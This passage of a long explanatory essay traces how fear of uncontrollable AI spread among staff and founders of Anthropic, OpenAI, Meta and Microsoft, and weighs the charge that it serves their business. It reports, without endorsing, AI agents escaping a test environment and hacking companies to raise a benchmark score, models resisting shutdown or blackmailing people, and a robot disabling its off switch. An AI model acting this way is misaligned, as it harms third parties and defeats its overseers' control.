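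The memo supports the founders' account, because Amodei wrote it before he had a company to promote. The demand to report to the board supports Hagey and Jin's account. Both can be right, since someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic has an extra reason to care who is in charge of it. But a quarrel over credit doesn't explain why the founders arranged for a trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic, to eventually choose three of the company's five directors.

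One founder says in the Anthropic conversation that he was reluctant to leave because he didn't know whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world. He argued for a long time that the group should start a non-profit and do only safety research, but gave way after concluding that this would not achieve what they wanted.

### What the staff read and discuss

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, spent several weeks at Anthropic in 2023 and described the visit in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023). Not every conversation was about extinction, but "dread was a dominant theme" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Roose wrote that he felt like a food writer at a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. He also reported that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's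 history of the American bomb project, was a recommended book at the company.

Rhodes published his book in the 1980s, and it is not about AI. It is easy to see why it appeals to people building a technology they fear, though they could draw opposite lessons from it. The scientists built the bomb before Germany did, but then had little say in how governments used it. In the Anthropic founders' conversation, one of them recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of a nuclear bomb because it seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously because they were worried. He thinks AI researchers made Fermi's mistake by treating it as arrogant to believe that their field might succeed.

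The books that Anthropic's staff recommend to one another at work probably didn't bring them to the company. Rhodes gave the staff a comparison for a fear that many of them already had. Bostrom influenced their vocabulary, as the paperclip thought experiment shows, but people can joke about paperclips without having read *Superintelligence*.

By February 2026 the staff were also discussing the model's mind. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's report for *The New Yorker*, describes researchers trying to understand it by examining the model's artificial neurons and running psychology experiments on the model. Amodei had meanwhile become wary of the mood that Roose described. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns against "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way.

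### The ties to effective altruism

Amodei's links to effective altruism are older than *Superintelligence*. In 2010, as a graduate student, he became the 43rd person to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, an Oxford organisation whose members promise to give away at least 10% of their income. Two other founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed it, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Amodei and Kaplan, then doctoral students, got to know each other on a car journey while discussing which charities do the most good. Giving What We Can began by asking people to give to the global poor, so an early signature isn't evidence of a person's views on AI. But it shows that Amodei was in touch with the movement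 before AI became one of its main causes.

Karnofsky, whose change of mind after reading Bostrom is the best documented, is the closest link. In 2016 he shared a house in San Francisco with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and he went on to marry Daniela. Brockman often visited, and became interested in some of the movement's ideas through Karnofsky. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on safety strategy. The company did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Fortune (2025). However, Dario Amodei had read Bostrom by the summer of 2016, so Karnofsky may not have introduced him to the argument.

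The movement was also well represented among the people who oversaw the company. In 2023 the board included Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had posted a timeline of AI risk on LessWrong eleven years earlier. Christiano was one of the trust's first five members. Three of the others had worked for GiveWell, Evidence Action or Effective Ventures, charities in or close to the movement.

Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from effective altruism. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. His sister told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there. They have good reasons to avoid the label. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor and an early investor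 in Anthropic, went to prison for fraud, and many people in the Trump administration blame effective altruists for exaggerating the dangers of AI.

Askell's description may be accurate for most employees. More than 60 current and former staff have signed the 10% pledge, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. That is about 1% of a workforce of 5,300, even if all of them still work there. But three of the seven founders have signed, so the ties are much stronger among the founders. All seven have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Canelakes points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that they can change their minds.

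### Hiring people who already agree

If one in ten AI engineers thinks AI might escape human control, and these engineers are nine times as likely as the others to join a certain company, half of its new staff will hold that view without anyone having changed their mind. Anthropic is more exposed to this selection effect than most companies because it advertises its concern about safety to potential applicants.

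The company also looks for such people. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic staff, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival laboratories combined. Mann had written about identifying as an effective altruist in 2019, before Anthropic existed. The company's safety policy can block projects that don't meet its rules, and one founder says that employees who are out of line with its safety values have to "get with the program or it doesn't work out".

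Selection also affects who stays, but the evidence for this is weaker. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Amodei credits "alignment with the mission", and Mann says that colleagues turned down offers from Meta because at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. But Google DeepMind kept 78%, and staff at a fast-growing company have financial reasons to stay. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The firm that collected the figures attributed this partly to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

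Agreement among Anthropic's staff is therefore weak evidence that anyone persuaded them. Some people did change their views after they started working on AI. The founder in charge of the company's computing power says he did not expect AI to advance so fast. Records of what employees believed when hired, and again a few years later, would show how common such changes are. The most useful records would be of people who joined for the pay or the technology and had no earlier ties to the founders or to effective altruism.

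## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the charge of self-interest

Before 2023, company leaders who feared losing control of AI had mostly said so separately, in blog posts, interviews and private emails. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning together. Critics soon replied that such warnings were good for the companies' business.

### One sentence and its signatories

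The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". They did not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was, or what anyone should do about it.

The organisers left these things out on purpose. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and few people at the leading companies had signed it. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune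 (2023) pointed out that the new statement had hardly more nuance, but didn't mention a pause. An executive could therefore sign it without promising to change anything.

The center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the companies, where some employees signed it. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and more than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. Hendrycks called this a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Altman had published his eight years earlier, but the description may fit some of the others.

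The table lists some of the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* and the jobs they held at the time.

| Company | Leaders who signed | Examples of other staff who signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Mira Murati, co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba | Jan Leike, who led an alignment team; Miles Brundage, head of policy research; a vice-president of engineering; a member of the sales and marketing staff |
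| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | Evan Hubinger; the leaders of the teams for systems and for the first stage of training |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim | Viktoriya Krakovna and Allan Dafoe; the chief information security officer; several software engineers |
| Microsoft | Chief technology officer Kevin Scott, chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz | Several researchers; a data scientist; a security adviser for Latin America |

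Several senior people elsewhere in Google signed too, but Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not. Meta's leaders didn't sign either, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who dismissed the whole idea, but a Meta research scientist and a director of marketing science there did. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The heads of Apple and Nvidia didn't sign either.

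The signatories' job titles show that the worry had spread beyond the companies' safety teams. How far it had spread is unknown, because nobody recorded how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign. Personal networks probably influenced who saw it. Five of the signatories, Hassabis, Legg, Krakovna, Paul Christiano and Google's Nancy Chang, had attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015.

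### The critics' case

On the day the statement was published, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collect the arguments that it was. They want to reconcile people worried about present harms with people worried about extinction, but they state flatly that talk of extinction benefits technology companies.

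The statement works as advertising, because anyone who warns that a product might end the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful. Investors learn that there is a race worth funding, and engineers learn that the work is historic.

Talk of extinction also takes attention away from other problems. A senator who spends a hearing on future superintelligence has less time to ask about copyright, surveillance, low pay for the workers who label data, or software that unfairly rejects job applicants. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Bristow and colleagues quote, explained why wealthy people might prefer the subject of extinction, which is one of the few harms from AI that money cannot protect them from. She wrote that they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

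Finally, companies that define the danger can influence the rules. A *Nature* editorial objected in June 2023 that talk of doomsday let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate about regulation. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a start-up may not. Companies can also ask for strict rules on machines that do not exist yet, which makes them look responsible while the products they already sell escape regulation. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology, accused OpenAI of this in a May 2023 blog post whose title referred to the company's "regulatory disinformation".

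Altman's behaviour that month gave Bryson and other critics a good example. He asked the US Senate to regulate AI and supported licences for the makers of the largest models. Then he went to Europe, where legislators were drafting a law that would apply to systems already on the market, and said OpenAI would leave the European Union if regulation went too far. CIO Dive reports that he withdrew the threat two days later.

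The charge of self-interest can hold even if nobody lied. Bristow and colleagues think that well-meaning academics can accidentally serve corporate interests when they talk about extinction. A company can also choose to publicise only those of its staff's sincere worries about AI that help it. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes an introduction by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, researchers who say nothing about the companies do not necessarily agree with them.

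### What defenders reply

Defenders point out that many of the people who spread the idea were not selling AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not run AI companies either. Many of the 2023 signatories were professors, and Hinton had resigned from Google. Academics have their own interests, such as grants, book sales and reputation, but their income doesn't rise with OpenAI's sales.

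Several executives had also voiced the concern before they had a company to promote. Legg did so two years before DeepMind, Altman ten months before OpenAI's launch and Dario Amodei five years before Anthropic. Their concern was therefore probably real at the start, but this doesn't show that they have expressed it honestly ever since.

Another reply is that leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly played the danger down. If fear of extinction sold AI, Nvidia should have encouraged it, since it makes most of the chips that companies use to train large models. Instead, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwave ovens work. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had said in 2018 that people need not worry about an AI overlord. But a message that helps one company may not help another. A young laboratory has to give investors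 and recruits a reason to choose it over Google, while Nvidia sells chips to all the laboratories and gains nothing by alarming their customers.

Some of the best evidence that employees' concern is sincere is awkward for the companies. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote publicly that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, added that senior employees tended to be more concerned. Nolan (2026) reports both remarks in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so a marketing department is unlikely to have chosen that message.

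### What the companies did about legislation

Lobbying is a better test of a company's motives than public statements, because a law can cost the company money. If the leading companies wanted rules that would burden their smaller competitors, they might have been expected to support SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken it. After legislators made many of them, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

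OpenAI's chief executive and the head of Google's AI laboratory had both signed the extinction statement the year before. Their companies' opposition to the bill counts against the theory that they wanted heavy regulation to shut out competitors. It fits much better with the critics' other suspicion, that executives will endorse a general warning and then resist a binding rule. It does not prove bad faith, since OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks, and a person can fear AI and still dislike a particular bill.

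California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill. This required little sacrifice, because Anthropic already published such a policy and would have to change less than some of its competitors. However, the law is unlikely to drive small companies out of business, because it spares them its main duties.

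Amodei and Altman took different approaches in Washington. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei attacked the idea in *The New York Times*, and the Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people in the industry see him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition. The charge is hard to test in this case, because state laws could have hurt Anthropic as well as its competitors.

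In 2023 Altman urged senators to introduce federal licences and outside audits. By May 2025 he was telling them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute records both positions in its assessment of AI companies and also notes that his tone had softened. He had once spoken of "lights out for all of us", but later expected life during the arrival of superintelligence to be "impressive but manageable".

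If Altman had proposed licences to keep out competitors, he should have wanted them more in 2025, when OpenAI was far richer and could easily have paid for them. A simpler commercial explanation for his change of position is that a company with a popular product doesn't want to wait for permission to release the next one. Altman may also have changed his mind as he watched people adapt to AI. His warnings became milder as OpenAI's business grew, but one would expect them to become stronger if fear were the main thing selling its products.

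Anthropic came into conflict with the American government in 2026. In June it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic's models. The dispute with the department began over the military use of Claude, so the lost work doesn't show how much business a company would lose by warning about extinction.

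### Anthropic tells investors about the end of the world

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its own filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

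Other passages resemble Bostrom's warnings, written in legal language. Models might resist shutdown, or blackmail people to stay in operation. A model that helped to build its successor could pass on flaws that engineers would struggle to find. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports that Anthropic doubted any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

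These disclosures are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks. This protects them, since shareholders who lose money find it harder to sue over a danger the company had described. Once a chief executive has publicly warned of extinction, the lawyers can hardly leave it out. Semafor had wondered the month before, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), how the lawyers would handle such a "doozy of a risk factor".

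Anthropic's choice of emphasis is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi, who takes the danger very seriously, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and presents alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If fear of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to dwell on it.

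A milder version of the fear seems to be good for business. In a letter to investors, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The company also tries to win business customers by stressing how careful it is. That reputation is most valuable if customers think AI is dangerous enough to need a careful supplier, but not so dangerous that nobody should build it.

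Anthropic also listed its own views on safety as a risk to its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that these views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". So the company expected its warnings to hurt its business, though apparently to a bearable degree, since outside estimates before the sale still valued it at 1.5 to 2 trillion dollars, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). The same article mentions that Anthropic disclosed possible harm to users' mental health and to children, so its concern about extinction did not keep present harms out of the one document where the law required it to discuss both.

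The filing also shows how far Anthropic would let the danger change its plans. In thezvi's reading, the core of the business is using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Amodei had joined more than 1,200 employees of AI companies in asking the government to help build tools for slowing AI down. But according to thezvi, Anthropic says in the filing that it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally and that the other measures must apply to the whole industry. A company can sincerely fear a race while competing in it, but Anthropic's investors are paying it to compete.

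### Profiting from an idea and inventing it

Much of the argument about the 2023 statement confuses profiting from a fear with inventing it or pretending to believe it. Companies have gained from talk of extinction, at least in recruitment and reputation, but the dates show that they didn't invent the idea. The claim that executives only pretended to believe it needs separate evidence for each person, and for the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic the evidence suggests that they were sincere. Critics can still defend the claim that commercial interest affects which fears companies publicise, how loudly they do so, and which laws they accept as a remedy. Whether talk of extinction takes money and attention away from present harms is a separate question, and Bristow and colleagues suggest that researchers should measure it.

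If the companies didn't create the field of AI safety, somebody else did. The information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues examined how in a study for the journal *First Monday* in 2024. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes her broader interest in who gets to define what AI is and what it is for. In the study, she and her colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group whose members share moral convictions as well as standards for what counts as knowledge. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety merged into one such community, with large amounts of money behind it, and they examine four activities that hold it together:

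- **Forums and career advice.** Newcomers learn the arguments on websites such as LessWrong, and advisers steer them towards jobs where they might reduce the risk.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely a disaster is. A number makes a speculative danger easier to compare with other causes, and so easier to fund.
- **Research papers.** Published work gives the subject academic standing and supplies problems for the next group of newcomers.
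- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for good answers to questions that the community has chosen, which draws in outsiders and teaches them to see the problem in its terms.

Each activity supports the others. A student might find the subject on a forum, win a prize, write a paper with the prize's judges and then take a job at an AI company. Ahmed and colleagues observe that members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, where they still influence the debate. This explains how staff at competing companies could come to share a vocabulary and worries without any company planning it.

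The field did, however, have financial ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded work on existential risk for years, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Donors like him may have invested because they were worried about the risk, but they then owned part of a company that benefited when others shared that worry.

The study also gives a reason for caution unrelated to profit. People who fund, teach, judge and hire one another can become very confident without facing much disagreement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built an intellectual world outside the universities escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. An engineer who came to an AI company through the forums and prizes may sincerely believe in the danger without ever having had to defend that belief to a colleague who rejected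 its premises.

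## Meta and Microsoft

Neither Meta nor Microsoft was founded out of concern about AI. Yann LeCun, who built up Meta's AI laboratory, knew the arguments about AI risk well and rejected them, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has publicly disputed them for years. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book, but the company said little about superintelligence until it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

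### Why LeCun thinks the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun ran AI research at Facebook (now Meta) from 2013 and later left to start his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI.

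LeCun's best-known argument appeared in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. Orangutans are clever but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They argued that AI never went through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give it.

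Bostrom would accept much of this, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis. His argument for the danger rests on a different thesis, that most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown.

LeCun answered that thesis in an online argument with Bengio and Stuart Russell, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot that earns points only for fetching coffee. If there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person, it succeeds 100% of the time if it presses the button and 99% if it doesn't. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, even if nobody gave the robot fear or ambition.

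LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build such a machine gave it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Designers can add terms to the objective. In Russell's example, a penalty for disabling a person would change the best plan if it was worth more than a hundredth of a coffee. If something still goes wrong, designers can add more terms, much as governments pass laws. Engineers can also change a machine's objectives directly, which nobody can do to a person. As a last resort, they could build a second machine solely to stop the first. LeCun thought the second machine would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

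He also doubts that today's technology leads to superintelligence. In Paris in September 2026 he said that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports. He thinks they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions, and is working on systems that learn an internal model of the physical world. The following month, in Seoul, he said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no machine will suddenly acquire superhuman powers and take over. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that he also described current AI as mostly reproducing knowledge people had already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. That exception is a big one, because a company that wanted AI to speed up its own AI research would need it to be good at both.

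### What his critics answer

During the 2019 argument, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant to show that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong, and had already put it into a system that reached billions of people. Competent engineers had made the mistake, and they could fix it because the system had no means of stopping them. Bostrom worries about a system that could stop them.

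Bengio thought the two sides mainly disagreed about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, given what was at stake.

The most damaging technical reply concerns a design that LeCun proposed in a 2022 paper. He described a machine with a fixed "intrinsic cost" module, which measures the machine's discomfort much as pain and hunger do in animals. The machine plans its actions to keep this cost low. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, pointed out that several of the suggested drives would give the machine reasons to act against its owners. For example, a robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it.

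LeCun also proposed drives for empathy, such as pleasure at human joy and praise, but described them in only a few phrases. Byrnes guessed that engineers might build them by having people label video frames according to whether anyone was happy or praising the robot, then training a neural network to predict the labels. The robot might then get the best score by strapping people to beds with heroin drips, since they would keep thanking it. More generally, a machine that searches for plans the network scores well will also find situations in which the score is wrong. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a score that stays reliable under this kind of search.

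Byrnes hasn't shown that LeCun's machine would be dangerous, because he was guessing at the details, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply on the same forum, suggests changes that might fix the design. But LeCun had called the dangerous behaviour "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and his paper doesn't supply those terms.

An accident in July 2026 tested both views. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environments were leaky and badly designed. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the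 accident, but the agents did harm just by trying to raise their score, without needing a survival instinct, which was Russell's point about the coffee. LeCun had also said in 2019 that only rather incompetent people would build such machines without proper safeguards, and by his own account one of the leading laboratories has now done so.

### Zuckerberg against the talk of doom

In November 2014, three months after Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited him to dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun and other Facebook staff. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that they tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI and failed.

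The disagreement became public in July 2017. Musk had told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Zuckerberg, answering questions in a live video, said that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them pretty irresponsible. He said they would delay benefits such as medical diagnosis and safer cars. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "pretty limited". Neither man addressed the other's argument. Musk's reply was an insult, and safer cars have no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

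By 2026 Zuckerberg had developed a detailed position on AI. He published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, summarised in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and gave an interview to *The New York Times* the same week, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026). On 10 August he published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He was surprised that the people developing AI were "so filled with doom", and could not see why anyone who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it.

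But Zuckerberg no longer dismisses the danger of losing control. In the essay he considers an AI system that improves itself until it gets a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Such a system would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. He calls the result "the singular superintelligence we fear". This is Bostrom's intelligence explosion followed by a decisive strategic advantage, though Zuckerberg doesn't mention Bostrom.

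His remedy is a balance of power. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. Someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases unfairly, but the courts would work better than they do today if everyone had one. In the same way, billions of people with their own AI agents would keep one another in check. Companies would use some of their computing power for self-improving AI, to stay competitive, and the large majority to serve people's own goals.

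This works only if the agents do what their owners want, so Zuckerberg has to explain how companies will ensure this. He redefines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals instead of the company's. He then argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, the companies must have solved alignment. But people trust plenty of products that later turn out to be faulty. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a harder problem for this argument, because a system with bad goals would behave well while it depended on people's trust. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for turning safety into a question of who has power over AI, even though whether anyone can control it "is no longer a theoretical question".

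The fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and OpenAI's founders shared it, but Meta also has a commercial reason to stress it. The Week's *Meta* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who thought the company lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one.

Zuckerberg offered one restraint, saying that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. But he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him.

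### Meta's staff

On the day Zuckerberg's newspaper article appeared, his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, joined other AI company staff in signing a statement that asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Zhao had come from OpenAI, and Zuckerberg had put him in charge of the scientific direction of Meta's new AI laboratory a year earlier, in July 2025, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025). In a comment published with his signature, Zhao wrote that AI would soon exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence and bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Zuckerberg, by contrast, warned in his August essay against delaying American models by even a month.

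Zhao and Zuckerberg partly agree. Zhao asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and Zuckerberg accepts that laboratories should coordinate if self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour. But Zhao signed a public warning in the same week that his employer was campaigning against the industry's pessimism. His signature is therefore better evidence of sincere concern than one from an employee of Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed.

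Some of Zhao's colleagues agreed with him. The copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), saved on the first day, lists 62 people from Meta. They include Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, as well as a network engineer, a content producer and a product manager. Their reasons varied. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety tests, compared facing a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, thought good outcomes were the most likely but wanted safety mechanisms in case of bad ones. Walker Smith and Song were reacting to what AI had recently done, and neither mentioned a book. Smith, a data engineer, called the Hugging Face hack a clear warning, and Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real flaws in software.

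Fewer than one in a thousand Meta employees had signed the statement on the first day. Globes' *מארק צוקרברג לא מאמין בתחזית אבדון הבינה המלאכותית*, an Israeli newspaper report, puts the roughly 8,000 people Meta dismissed in May 2026 at about 10% of its workforce, which leaves some 70,000. Most of those who didn't sign work on advertising, social networks and other products, and may never have seen the statement. Nobody has published internal messages or a survey showing how often Meta's ordinary staff talk about AI safety, or what they thought of Zuckerberg's essay.

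### Gates's views and Microsoft's policy

In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, Bill Gates named *Superintelligence* as one of three books that had shaped his thinking on AI, though he didn't agree with everything in them. He also signed the statement on extinction risk that May. He had left Microsoft's board in 2020 and no longer had a formal say in the company's decisions.

Microsoft, meanwhile, was moving faster on AI. In February 2023 it put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Gates's endorsement of Bostrom is therefore a poor guide to how Microsoft behaved. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, had been discussing AI safety since before *Superintelligence* was published, so he didn't need Gates to introduce him to the subject.

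AI safety became part of Microsoft's strategy after the company hired Mustafa Suleyman to run its consumer AI business in March 2024. He had co-founded DeepMind and pressed for its ethics board, and he had recently published a popular book on AI.

### Suleyman's book and the draft code

*The Coming Wave* (2023), which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, covers both AI and synthetic biology. Both are becoming cheaper and easier to spread, and he argues that societies have almost never managed to stop a useful technology from spreading. He defines containment as the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He thinks a failure to contain these technologies could lead to catastrophe, but the surveillance needed to prevent every misuse could lead to dictatorship, and giving up new technology would lead to stagnation. He recommends ten steps, including a huge programme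 of technical safety research, outside audits, and limits on the supply of advanced chips to gain time. He also urges critics of AI to help build it, as he had done himself.

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman worries more about people misusing powerful tools than about a machine with its own goals, the main concern of *Superintelligence*. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* when the book came out, he called the debate about existential risk a "completely bonkers distraction" from more practical problems, though he also thought companies should be very wary of letting AI improve itself. Gates later called *The Coming Wave* his favourite book on AI. Suleyman had worked on the subject for more than a decade before writing the book, so it can't have converted him, but it made his views plain to Microsoft before the company hired him.

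In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. The timing had an obvious business reason, since a new agreement with OpenAI had just freed the company to pursue general AI on its own. He promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and serve people. Two years earlier he had called existential risk a distraction, but he centred this announcement on Bostrom's control problem, asking how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers.

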